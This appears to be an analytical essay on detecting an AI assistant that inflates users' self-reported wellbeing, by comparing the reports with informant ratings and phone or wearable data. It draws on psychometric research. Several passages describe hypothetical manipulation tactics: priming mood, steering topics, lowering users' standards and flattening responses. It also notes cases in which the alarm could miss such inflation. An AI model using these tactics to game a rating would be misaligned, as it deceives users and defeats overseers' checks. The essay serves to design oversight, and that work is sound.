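# Divergence between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing as a signal of manipulation

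## What the gap is and what can widen it

A company that builds an AI assistant can ask its users to rate how their lives are going and train the assistant to raise those ratings. The ratings may rise because users' lives improve or because the way they answer changes. One proposed check is to compare users' own ratings with evidence from people who know them and from their behaviour. A widening gap would be a warning that the assistant may be manipulating the ratings.

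Ruth, an imagined user, talks to such an assistant most evenings. Every Sunday she rates in the app how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, from 0 to 10. Over eight weeks her rating rises from 5 to 7. Her sister answers the same question about Ruth each Sunday, and gives a 5 in both the first week and the eighth. Ruth's sleep log shows the same short, broken nights throughout.

Ruth's rating is a self-report, a person's own rating of their wellbeing, mood or satisfaction. Her sister's is an informant report, a rating of Ruth's wellbeing by someone who knows her well. The sleep log is a behavioural marker, something a person does, or a bodily signal, that researchers take as evidence of wellbeing. Informant reports and behavioural markers are both outside measures. The gap is the self-report minus an outside measure on the same scale. Ruth's gap against her sister's rating has risen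 from 0 to 2. If the assistant caused that rise without a matching rise in her wellbeing, this is report inflation.

Psychologists have no gold standard that would settle whether it did. In *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2018) defines subjective wellbeing as a person's own evaluation of their life as a whole, which outsiders cannot observe. But he also warns that people may misremember how they felt, give weight to irrelevant things, or not want to answer honestly. So when Ruth and her sister disagree, we can't assume that either is right.

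### The arithmetic

Write W for Ruth's true wellbeing. W is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that researchers infer from what several imperfect measures have in common. In the simplest model each measure is W plus two kinds of error:

self-report = W + B₁ + N₁

outside measure = W + B₂ + N₂

B is rater bias, a rater's general tendency to score high or low. N is noise, which differs from week to week and averages out over time. Subtract the second line from the first and W disappears:

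gap = (B₁ − B₂) + (N₁ − N₂)

This is why the gap looks attractive as an alarm. It should stay the same whether Ruth's life gets better or worse. If her sister always scores a point low, the gap is 1 every week, which is harmless because the alarm depends on changes in the gap. Anything that raises only Ruth's rating adds to B₁ and widens the gap. An error that moves both measures in the same direction (a shared error) cancels just as W does, so it doesn't change the gap.

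True wellbeing cancels out of the gap only if both measures respond to it equally. Suppose Ruth's rating moves a full point for each point of true wellbeing, but her sister's moves half a point because she sees only part of Ruth's life. The gap then contains a leftover ½W. If Ruth's wellbeing improves by two points, her rating rises by 2 and her sister's by 1, so the gap widens by 1 without any manipulation. Manipulation can also go undetected. If Ruth's wellbeing falls by two points while the assistant inflates her rating by one, both ratings drop by 1 and the gap doesn't change.

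Sleep is also measured in different units from life satisfaction, so hours can't be subtracted from a satisfaction score. The usual remedy is to standardise each measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). The two measures can still respond differently to a change in wellbeing, because a standardised measure moves with wellbeing only as strongly as it correlates with it. As a hypothetical example, if life satisfaction correlated with true wellbeing at 0.7 and sleep at 0.2, a real improvement of one standard deviation in wellbeing would open a gap of half a standard deviation between them, even without manipulation.

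### How an assistant could raise the rating alone

The simplest method is to cheer the user up just before the question appears. The classic evidence that this should work comes from two experiments in Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then judged their lives. In the other, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days. In both experiments, people in the happier condition reported more satisfaction with their lives. In the telephone experiment, the difference vanished when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their present mood as a shortcut for judging their whole life, unless they can see where the mood came from.

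If that effect were typical, self-reports would be close to useless for this purpose. The weather difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse at about 1.5. He also cites samples of 90,000 observations in Australia and about a million in the United States, in which the weather made essentially no difference. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about how people misattribute their moods, and that the large weather studies never measured mood. That is a fair point about the weather, but other researchers went on to test mood itself and found a much smaller effect. Lucas describes nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals, which had averaged about 11 people per condition. The combined effect was around 0.15 standard deviations,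 less than a tenth of the original average, or roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

The topics an assistant raises before someone rates their wellbeing may affect the rating more than the assistant's cheerfulness does. The economist Angus Deaton (2012) reports the large exception to these small effects in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*. In early 2009, the polling firm Gallup randomly chose half of its daily respondents to answer political questions first. Those people then placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower on an 11-rung ladder running from the worst possible life to the best. Deaton calculated that this was only slightly less than the effect of becoming unemployed. When Gallup later added a question about the respondent's personal life between the political questions and the ladder, the difference fell below 0.1 of a rung. In *Understanding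 context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, Deaton and Stone (2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction.

So the effect depends on what a topic brings to mind for a particular person, and an assistant that has talked with Ruth for eight weeks has a good record of how she responds to different topics. It could bring up her garden rather than her rent before she gives a rating. The Gallup effect lowered ratings, and we don't know whether pleasant topics would raise them as much. The buffer question is encouraging, though, because a company could put a fixed one before every rating, and the assistant couldn't change it.

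Choosing when to ask should raise scores less, at least for questions about life as a whole. In Deaton's data, people reported better moods at weekends, but their ladder ratings of their lives stayed flat across the week. An assistant that waited until Saturday to ask would get somewhat higher scores on "how did you feel yesterday?" but almost no increase in reported life satisfaction.

A quarter of a point is small for one person, but it may not be small compared with the improvement an assistant could honestly achieve. Deaton found that even very large economic shocks have small effects on average ratings. Training that rewards the average rating would reinforce any behaviour that raises it by a quarter of a point, whether or not that behaviour helps anyone.

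The assistant could also lower Ruth's standards without changing her mood. Suppose it tells her every evening that most people her age sleep badly and that plenty have it worse. After two months, she rates her life a 7 instead of a 5, though the life itself hasn't changed. Health care researchers call this change in the standard a person uses to rate their life "response shift". *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, found that patients recalibrated in much this way, by comparing themselves with their own earlier health or with people in poorer health.

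Ruth is arguably better off on Lucas's definition, since she now sincerely judges her life to be better. Deaton disagrees and follows the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that a hungry and ill person can still report happiness after having "learned to have 'realistic' desires". Sen thought it a serious mistake to count such a person's losses as small. Anyone who uses the gap as an alarm in effect agrees with Sen, because the alarm treats a higher rating as an error when it results from lowered standards.

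### Causes that involve no manipulation

People's standards also change without an assistant influencing them. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023). They found that 130 of the studies detected response shift, but only 16.3 per cent of the 4,868 individual effects tested showed it. Where people had recalibrated their scale, the median change was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, which is larger than the mood effect in the nine replications. Most of this research concerns patients whose health has changed, so users of a chat app may shift less.

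Some of these shifts are a by-product of good care. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that recovery, clearer thinking and education about the illness can all change how psychiatric outpatients answer the same questions. These changes can also lower a rating. For example, a patient who learns that bad sleep can be part of depression may start to count it and report more symptoms than before. Nobody would call it manipulation when a physiotherapist helps someone with a permanent injury stop comparing each day with their old life, yet this looks the same in the numbers as what the assistant did to Ruth.

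Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) explain in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* that a response shift always produces a discrepancy between the change in a rating and the change in the thing it measures, but other causes can produce one too, so researchers have to rule them out. Asking Ruth to re-rate her first week by her present standard is an unreliable way to do this because it depends on her memory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik studied 11,056 Germans who had rated their lives every year for a decade and then picked a line graph to describe how their satisfaction had changed. The economists interpreted the results as showing a confusion between feeling happy and feeling better.

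Another possibility is that Ruth has improved in ways her sister cannot yet see. Even in ordinary times, people who know each other well agree only moderately about wellbeing, and worry or loneliness can lift well before behaviour changes. The closest evidence from a chatbot comes from a trial of PEACH, a smartphone personality coach, described in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024). The trial involved 1,523 adults who each wanted to change one trait. They exchanged messages with the chatbot twice a day for three months and reported more change in that trait than people still waiting to start. Friends, relatives and partners saw smaller changes in people who wanted more of a trait, and no significant change in people who wanted less of one.

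There are two possible explanations for that gap. The most popular goal was to reduce negative emotionality, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and friends may not notice the absence of anxiety. Alternatively, people who had spent three months trying to change themselves may have wanted to believe that it had worked. If friends were merely slow to notice, their ratings should catch up in time. The project team's summary in Open Access Government (2021) reports that both kinds of change lasted three months after the coaching ended, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

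Ruth's sister may also be seeing less of her. If they used to have dinner on Thursdays and now only text, the sister's 5 partly reflects how Ruth was two months ago. This is hard to classify as measurement error, because the assistant may be the reason for the missed dinners. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models and wellbeing, cites press reports in which families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep. When an informant loses touch with the user, someone should find out why instead of dropping that informant from the data, because the lost contact may be a clue to the assistant's influence.

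Sensor errors can widen the gap between self-reported and measured wellbeing. A tracker with a loose strap fails to record some sleep. A software update can change how trackers count waking in the night, which can open a gap for thousands of users at once.

### Average, spread and correlation

A company with many users can check more than whether the gap has grown. Inflation can change the average gap, its spread across users, or the correlation between the two measures (which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people who score high on one also score high on the other). It can change one of these without changing the others, and so can response shift. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2024) distinguishes a scale shift, in which every answer moves by the same amount, from a scale stretch, in which a point on the scale comes to represent a larger or smaller change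 in life. Sébille and colleagues explain that a uniform shift changes averages, while stretching or shrinking also changes how widely the ratings vary and how closely they move together.

To illustrate the differences, suppose true wellbeing varies across users with a standard deviation of one point, and each measure adds independent noise with the same standard deviation.

| What changes | Average gap | Spread of the gap (standard deviation) | Correlation |
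|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Every self-report rises by 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| One self-report in ten rises by 3 | 0.3 | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| Self-reports respond half as strongly to wellbeing | 0 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| The outside measure's noise doubles in variance | 0 | 1.73 | 0.41 |

If the gap rises by 0.3 for every user, only the average changes, and the change is about the size of an ordinary recalibration. An assistant that badly misleads a tenth of its users can produce the same average, but it also makes the gap vary more from user to user.

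If the assistant ended every conversation on the same warm note, people in a bad month and people in a good month might give more similar answers, so that self-reports responded half as strongly to differences in wellbeing. The correlation between self-reports and external measures would fall sharply while the average gap between them stayed at zero. In practice the average gap would probably rise too, since an assistant rewarded for high ratings would raise the low ones and leave the high ones alone.

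Noisier sensors produce nearly the same spread and correlation as the misled tenth, and only the average differs. A sensor that drifts in one direction would remove even that difference. Telling such causes apart requires tests beyond measuring the gap.

### Asking later

Asking the question long after the conversation eases some of these problems. Anderson and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Purdue University want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They propose that this mode include follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale alongside outcomes specific to the user's decision, such as regret or progress towards a goal. Companies would use the answers first to evaluate the assistant and, once researchers had validated them, to train it.

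Their reason is that standard training rewards whatever a person prefers at the end of a single exchange. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be correct on any given evening. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, but ratings of single replies won't reflect that harm. Data on later outcomes is sparse and noisy, so training drifts towards immediate approval, which is a more plentiful signal.

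They respond to the objection that long-term follow-up is too noisy and too intrusive to train on. They concede that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy, but argue that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a reasonable reply to the privacy worry, since users would opt in. It is a weaker reply to the worry about noise, and people who opt in and then answer a questionnaire three weeks later may not resemble those who drift away.

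A delay does deal with mood and timing. Any good mood from Sunday's conversation should have faded by the Thursday week, and the assistant no longer picks the moment or the topic that comes before the question. But if Ruth's standard has dropped, that would still affect her answer, because the follow-up is also a self-report. And once the company trains on the follow-ups, they would no longer be a held-out measure, one that nobody uses to train or reward the assistant, so it would need a different one to check the assistant against.

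## How much people and those who know them normally disagree

A gap between how people rate their own wellbeing and how someone who knows them rates it means little until we know how large such gaps usually are. A 2009 meta-analysis of 44 samples, with 8,897 people in total, found an average correlation of 0.42 between self-ratings and ratings by informants, the people who know them. This means that people who rate themselves one standard deviation above average are rated, on average, only 0.42 standard deviations above average by informants.

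Agreement was highest for life satisfaction and happiness, lower for pleasant feelings and lowest for unpleasant ones. It was also higher when people were older, when questionnaires had several questions, and when several informants gave ratings. If an app asks Ruth one question and consults one sister, agreement is likely to be at the lower end.

*Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (Mõttus, Realo and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar figure in a much larger sample. It compared the answers of 20,886 Estonian adults with those of one informant each, usually a partner. The correlation was 0.48 for a life-satisfaction score built from three questions, and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the individual questions.

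These correlations measure whether two raters put people in roughly the same order. The average ratings can match even when the order differs, and they usually do. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 33,033 people, found that self-ratings and informant ratings of personality differed by only about 0.04 standard deviations on average. *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning* (Chrystal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small exercise trial with older adults in which participants and informants both gave an average of 5.11 on a seven-point life-satisfaction scale at the start. So across many users, an average gap near zero is normal even though individual gaps vary widely.

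### The Toronto families

A correlation doesn't show which rater is wrong. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (Zou, Schimmack and Gere, 2013) estimated how much of each rating reflects wellbeing and how much reflects the rater. The study recruited 335 University of Toronto students who lived with both biological parents. The students and their parents, 1,005 people in all, each rated their own wellbeing and that of the other two family members over the past six months. Most families did this in separate rooms at the laboratory, and the rest did it at home, where each person sealed their answers in an envelope and signed across the flap.

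The questionnaires covered four indicators of wellbeing: satisfaction with life as a whole, how often the person had pleasant feelings, how often they had unpleasant ones, and average satisfaction with six areas such as health, housing and friendships.

Informants answered from the other person's point of view. A student rating their father judged whether he would call his own life close to ideal, not whether the student thought he had a good life. With this wording, the alarm could miss lowered standards. Suppose the assistant lowers Ruth's standards and her sister notices that Ruth now seems content with less. If the sister is asked how Ruth sees her life, she should raise her rating too, so no gap would appear. But she can keep her rating at 5 if she is asked how well Ruth's life is going. A company that wants to catch lowered standards has to ask the second question, although most of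 the evidence on normal disagreement concerns the first.

Zou and colleagues used four indicators, each reported by four kinds of rater (the person, their child, their mother and their father), which gave 16 variables. They fitted a latent-variable model to the correlations among these variables.

The model starts with agreement between raters. If a father and his daughter make unrelated errors, their ratings of his life satisfaction can correlate only because both respond to his actual life satisfaction. A rating's loading is how strongly it responds. If both ratings are also standardised, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. The model estimated a loading of 0.60 for self-ratings of life satisfaction. If an informant's loading is the same, the two ratings should correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. *How to Build a Monster Model of Well-Being*, a Replication Index blog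 post that works through the same data, reports similar correlations between self-ratings and ratings by children (0.38), mothers (0.31) and fathers (0.37).

The model also has to explain why one rater's answers hang together. A mother's ratings of her son's friendships, housing and moods correlated more strongly with one another than with the father's ratings of the same things. Zou and colleagues attributed this to rater bias and gave each rater one bias factor, an unobserved tendency that pushes all of that rater's answers up or down together. For Ruth's rating of her life satisfaction, the model is:

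self-report = 0.60 × life satisfaction + Ruth's bias + noise

There is independent evidence of this tendency. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* estimated it from how favourably people rated their own personalities, and found that those who rated themselves more favourably also reported more satisfaction with their lives.

Zou and colleagues treated wellbeing as a whole as a further latent variable that underlies the two kinds of satisfaction and is influenced by the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Life satisfaction loaded on it at 0.96, so a self-rating of life satisfaction loads on wellbeing at 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.58. Squaring that gives the share of the rating's variance that reflects wellbeing, about 33 per cent. The shares were similar for the other indicators when each came from a single rater.

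The researchers also tested whether people rate themselves more accurately than their relatives do. They compared a model in which each kind of rater had its own loadings with one in which all raters had the same loadings. They used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as a model fits better and rises as it uses more parameters. A difference of more than ten counts as very strong evidence for the model with the lower score. Making the loadings equal lowered the score from 31,102 to 30,993, so one rating from a close relative was about as valid as the person's own.

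Mothers and fathers agreed with each other more than any other pair did, at 0.47 for life satisfaction. Zou and colleagues considered whether parents might be better informants than their children. They rejected this because people's self-ratings agreed slightly more with their children's ratings than with those of the other informants, and concluded that parents share some error. But a mother and father can both act as informants only for their child, so the high figure could partly mean that students are easier to read than middle-aged parents. Shared error is still plausible, since parents see their child in the same settings and talk about what they see. Ruth's mother and sister probably talk about her on the phone too.

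### What the other two-thirds contains

Random noise explains only a small part of the variance in self-ratings that informants' ratings don't share. Replication Index puts the reliability of the three-question life-satisfaction scale at about 85 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the variance is noise. If 36 per cent is shared with informants, nearly half is consistent within the person but not reflected in anyone else's ratings. The same post cites a 1996 study in which people's life-satisfaction ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.77, while each correlated with informants' ratings at just under 0.5. Asking Ruth again next Sunday would therefore mostly reproduce whatever is peculiar to her first answer.

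Whether that half is error is open to dispute. *Personality and Life-Satisfaction* (Schimmack, 2024) states that the model treats variance that raters share as valid and variance unique to one rater as error. That assumption is awkward for something Lucas defines as a person's own evaluation of their life. Ruth may have a worry about her health that nobody else knows about. It makes her life worse in her own view and lowers her rating for good reason, but the model would count its effect as error because no informant's rating reflects it.

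Replication Index replies that if self-ratings were more valid than informant ratings, they should agree with informant ratings more than informants agree with one another, and they don't. I think this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The comparison covers only the part of wellbeing that informants can see. Even an accurate report of Ruth's private worry can't raise her agreement with her sister. It is therefore safest to read "one-third valid" as "one-third visible to other people".

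Informants do have some advantages. Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz (2009), in *Subjective Well-Being*, point out that admitting to unhappiness can feel like admitting to failure, and that people control their tone of voice less well than their answers to a questionnaire. But they note that an informant usually sees someone in only a few settings. Their study of 136 students supported self-reports, which correlated highly with a range of alternative measures. Some of those measures, such as 42 daily mood reports, also came from the students themselves, so shared error may explain part of the correlation.

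### What averaging several raters buys

Averaging ratings from several informants can make up for the weakness of each one. Suppose a third of the variance in a single rating is valid and two-thirds is error. Averaging preserves the valid variance, because every informant is rating the same wellbeing, but independent errors partly cancel. With two informants, the error variance halves to one-third, so 50 per cent of the total variance is valid. With three, the error variance falls to two-ninths and the valid share rises to 60 per cent.

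The gain is smaller when raters' errors are correlated. If v is the valid share of one rating, n the number of raters and c the correlation between their errors, then:

valid share of the average = v / [v + (1 − v)(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

The correlation of 0.47 between mothers and fathers implies a c of about 0.2 if a third of each rating is valid.

| Number of raters | Independent errors | Errors correlate at 0.2 | Errors correlate at 0.5 |
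|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 83% | 64% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 71% | 50% |

If informants' errors were independent, a company could in principle get as close to the truth as it liked by recruiting more informants. If their errors correlate at 0.2, the valid share would be only about 71 per cent even with a thousand relatives. Ruth's sister and a colleague who has never met the family are a better pair than her sister and her mother, because their errors are probably less correlated.

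Zou and colleagues got similar figures when they combined all four indicators. A self-rating correlated with the wellbeing factor at 0.62, the average of three informants' ratings at 0.77, and the average of all four ratings at 0.81. Squaring these gives valid shares of 38, 59 and 66 per cent. Nobody in the study had more than two informants, so the figures for three informants and for all four raters are projections from the model.

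The four-rater average is the best estimate of wellbeing, but it would be a poor outside measure because it includes Ruth's own rating. Anything that inflated her rating would also raise the measure meant to check it. The company should average the informants' ratings and keep the self-report separate. Averaging more informants reduces the normal spread of the gap less than the table might suggest, because the error in Ruth's own rating remains. Going from one independent informant to three reduces the spread by only about 18 per cent. Phones and wearables could add measures that have their own errors, but those errors have little to do with family gossip.

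### Who the informant is and what they're asked

Loneliness is a useful test because it matters to wellbeing and an assistant could plausibly make it worse. Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up*, had both members of 608 couples rate their own loneliness and their partner's. Self-ratings and partner ratings correlated at 0.55 on an eight-question scale, but at only 0.22 on the single statement "I feel lonely".

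The problem seems to lie in the partners' answers. People's own answers to the blunt statement correlated reasonably well with their partners' answers to most of the longer questionnaires, at 0.42 to 0.44. But partners' answers to the blunt statement barely correlated even with the other ratings they gave the same person. Mund and colleagues suggest that calling your partner lonely may threaten how you see yourself. An indirect question, such as how often the person feels left out, avoids the word "lonely".

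People's partners also rated them as lonelier than they rated themselves, by 0.14 to 0.31 standard deviations. This is a positive gap, with self-reported wellbeing higher than the partner's rating, and it is as large as the inflation in the earlier table of hypothetical changes, even though no assistant was involved. In another study by the same researchers, friends made up about half of the informants, and average self-ratings and informant ratings matched on every measure but one. A company that replaced friends with partners halfway through a comparison could therefore produce a false alarm through that change alone.

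A company that relies on informants will know least about its loneliest users, and some users will have no informant at all. Lonelier people in that study had ratings from fewer informants. In Estonia, about 73,000 people completed the survey, but fewer than 21,000 also had a usable informant report, and those without one were slightly less satisfied with their lives.

### Where inflation would appear in the model

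If the assistant inflates Ruth's ratings, the change should appear in her bias factor. Zou and colleagues measured their families only once, so their model can't separate a new bias from a lifelong one. A company would need to fit the model to data from two or more times and check whether the link between ratings and wellbeing had changed.

*Statistical Approaches to Analyzing Well-being Data* (Eid, 2018) describes the loading as the slope of the line that relates a rating to the latent variable, here wellbeing. The line also has an intercept, the rating we'd expect at a fixed reference level of wellbeing. If an extra point of wellbeing raises ratings by as much in week eight as in week one, the loading hasn't changed. If people with the same wellbeing also give the same average rating in both weeks, the intercept hasn't changed either.

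Suppose that over eight weeks the average informant rating rises by 0.12 standard deviations and the average self-report rises by 0.42. With loadings of 0.60 for both, the informants' rise implies that wellbeing improved by 0.20. That improvement should have raised self-reports by 0.12 too, which leaves 0.30 unexplained. If the company constrains the intercepts to be the same in both weeks and holds the mean of the bias factor constant, the model will fit badly. Letting the self-report intercept rise improves the fit, and the size of that rise, 0.30, is the size of the discrepancy.

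Several indicators help locate the change. An assistant rewarded for one life-satisfaction question might raise Ruth's answers to that question without changing her ratings of her housing and moods, which would appear as a higher intercept for that indicator. If it made her more positive about everything, all of her self-ratings would rise, which would appear as a higher average on her bias factor. The warm closing note described earlier would lower the loading. An assistant that misled only a tenth of its users would make the bias factor vary more from person to person.

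These checks work on groups of users, so they can't establish that Ruth has been misled. They also require at least one measure whose standard stays constant. In the example, the calculation attributes the unexplained 0.30 to self-reports only because it assumes that informants' standards haven't changed. If informants had become harsher by 0.30, the numbers would look the same. An error that raised every measure together would look like a real improvement. A changed intercept may also be an ordinary response shift, so it is a reason to investigate the assistant rather than proof that it manipulated users.

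### Disagreement about change

Most of these studies compare different people at a single time, but the alarm depends on change within a person, where agreement can be far worse. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed 259 American college students for a year and a half, along with people who knew them well. The changes students reported in their own personalities didn't correlate with the changes their informants reported. This study measured personality rather than wellbeing, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of 1,630 older adults in which agreement over time was strong. But that study's measurements were about six and a half years apart, so people had much longer to change.

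Changes in wellbeing are hard to measure over short periods. Suppose a rating's variance is 36 per cent valid, 49 per cent stable bias and 15 per cent noise, and true wellbeing in week one correlates with true wellbeing in week eight at 0.9. Subtracting the first week's rating from the eighth's removes the stable bias, but it also removes most of the true differences between people and doubles the noise. Two raters who agree at 0.36 about the level of wellbeing would then agree at only about 0.19 about how it changed, so Ruth's sister could miss a real improvement without being a bad informant.

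Noise also creates apparent improvement. Eid warns that it makes people with low first scores seem to gain more than others, even when true change is unrelated to where they started. With 15 per cent noise, people who first rate themselves two standard deviations below average should rate themselves about 0.3 standard deviations higher the next time. Their informants' errors are separate, so the informants' ratings don't rise with theirs, and the gap widens. This matters for an assistant that people start using in a bad week. The company can reduce the problem by collecting several ratings before it starts measuring change.

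The best evidence on whether patients or clinicians see more improvement comes from trials of psychotherapy for depression. *Self-reported versus clinician-rated symptoms of depression as outcome measures in psychotherapy research* (Cuijpers, Li and colleagues, 2010) combined 48 trials, with 2,462 participants, in which both patients and clinicians rated the patients' symptoms. The therapy group's advantage over the control group was 0.20 standard deviations larger in the clinicians' ratings than in the patients' own (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). The difference between the most common clinician scale and the most common self-report scale was 0.15.

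Many researchers had feared the opposite, that patients might exaggerate the benefits of therapy out of hope or gratitude because they know whether they have had it. In the PEACH coaching trial, users did report more change than their friends saw, so the direction in which people and outsiders disagree about improvement is not fixed.

Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, repeated the analysis with 91 trials and found a smaller difference of 0.12. The difference was 0.10 where the clinicians didn't know who had received therapy and 0.20 where they did or the trial report didn't say. This suggests that clinicians who know about the treatment overstate its effect, but the evidence is thin because only 17 trials were in the second group and the confidence interval for their difference ran from −0.03 to 0.43.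 In trials with general adult samples, patients' and clinicians' ratings showed the same effect.

It is also unclear who was right when the clinicians didn't know. Miguel and colleagues suggest that clinicians may notice changes in behaviour or expression that patients overlook, or that patients may judge more realistically because they know more about their symptoms. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* reports that, in clinical experience, chronically depressed patients are often slower than their clinicians to recognise their own improvement.

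A hopeful outside rater can hide inflated self-ratings from the alarm. If Ruth's sister is pleased that Ruth has found help and overstates her improvement by 0.2 standard deviations, the assistant can inflate Ruth's own rating by the same amount without changing the gap between the two ratings. A sister who dislikes chatbots could understate the improvement and set off a false alarm.

It would be hard to hide from Ruth's sister that Ruth uses an assistant, but she needn't know which version. The company could randomly assign users to the current version or a new one without telling them or their informants which they have. Informants' general hopes and suspicions about chatbots should then be about the same in both groups, so a difference between the groups' average gaps would be much harder to attribute to those attitudes.

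## What phones and wearables can and cannot confirm

Phones and wearables can provide an outside measure that isn't affected by a relative's opinion of chatbots. They also work for users who have nobody to act as an informant. The usefulness of their data depends on the marker and on whether the company wants to know about one user or thousands.

### Smiles on an unlocked phone

In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) analysed 405,448 video clips from 233 American adults. Participants installed Google Research's software on their own phones and used the phones as usual for a week. For up to ten minutes after each unlock, the front camera recorded eight-second clips whenever a face was in view.

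A neural network trained on 130,451 images labelled by human raters estimated the probability that the person was smiling in each frame. It classified about 91 per cent of test images correctly. Poh and colleagues averaged the logarithm of this probability over the clip and called the result smile intensity, although it measures how likely a smile is rather than how broad. They then subtracted each person's average, so that people who habitually smile more didn't count as happier.

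Smiling was lowest on Mondays and highest on Sundays. Average smiling on each day of the week correlated at 0.92 with the happiness Americans reported in a daily Gallup poll. Smiling by hour of the day correlated at 0.80 with positive feelings in an earlier study that used the day reconstruction method, in which people recall the previous day and rate how they felt at each point.

The study didn't compare participants' smiles with their own ratings, so both correlations are with other people's answers. The 0.92 figure also comes from only seven pairs of averages. Helliwell and Wang (2011), in *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being*, analysed 527,281 responses to the same poll and found that feelings were about equally good on every weekday and better at weekends. Almost anything that rises at weekends will therefore correlate strongly with the poll. Time with friends and family rises from 5.4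 hours a day to 7.1, so the smiles may partly reflect company. People have little reason to put on a smile for their own phone, as Poh and colleagues point out, but someone reading a friend's message may still be smiling at the friend.

Helliwell and Wang, like Deaton, found no such weekly pattern in ratings of life as a whole. If a company subtracted Ruth's smile score from her life satisfaction, the gap would tend to shrink on weekends and widen on Mondays, whatever the assistant did. Smiles are a more plausible check on how she says she felt yesterday.

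### Why averages can agree when individuals don't

Suppose four users rate their mood on a Monday and again the following Sunday, while their phones score their smiling on the same scale.

| User | Change in mood rating | Change in smiling |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 |
| B | +2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +2 |
| D | −1 | +3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The averages agree perfectly, yet the users whose mood improved most are the ones whose smiling increased least.

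Averaging hides this because it cancels whatever differs from person to person. Suppose the day of the week shifts both mood and smiling slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Everything else that affects them is unrelated and has a standard deviation of 1. One person's daily mood and smiling would then correlate at only 0.02. In an average over 233 people, the unrelated part of the smile score shrinks to 1/√233, or 0.066, while the weekly pattern stays at 0.15. The correlation with averages from a very large poll would be:

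0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.066²) ≈ 0.92

So we could get Google's result even if a person's smiles revealed almost nothing about their mood beyond what the calendar already tells us.

Studies that compare people's facial expressions with their own ratings find weaker links. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, 148 people watched videos meant to provoke particular emotions. Their expressions correlated with their ratings at 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety. Mood is harder to detect from faces in everyday life. In *MoodCam*, Islam, Zhang and Bae (2024) photographed 25 people's faces during ordinary phone use for four weeks and asked for their mood three times a day. Given one moment of pleasant mood and one of unpleasant mood, their best model would correctly identify which was which about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

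Even a strong correlation across people needn't hold for one person over time. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example that faster people are often more accurate, but anyone who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. An alarm about Ruth therefore needs a marker that tracks changes in her own wellbeing.

### Stress and the heart

Stress should be relatively easy to confirm, since it has well-known effects on the body and many wearables report a stress score. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* (Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies that measured both reported stress and cardiovascular activity during ordinary days. Of 135 analyses, 28 per cent found a statistically significant link in the expected direction, and another 7 per cent came close. The share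 with a significant link was 48 per cent for simple questions about feeling stressed and 12 per cent for questions about the demands of a current task.

Chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent, so there is probably some real link. But a count of significant results doesn't show how strong the link is, and small studies can miss a real link. The link appeared more often in people at risk of illness (five of seven analyses), possibly because their stress varies more during the day.

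In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues (2023) followed 83 first-year medical and biomedical students through a week of high-stakes exams and a week without any. The exam week was stressful regardless of what the students reported. They answered six surveys a day and wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, skin temperature, movement and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

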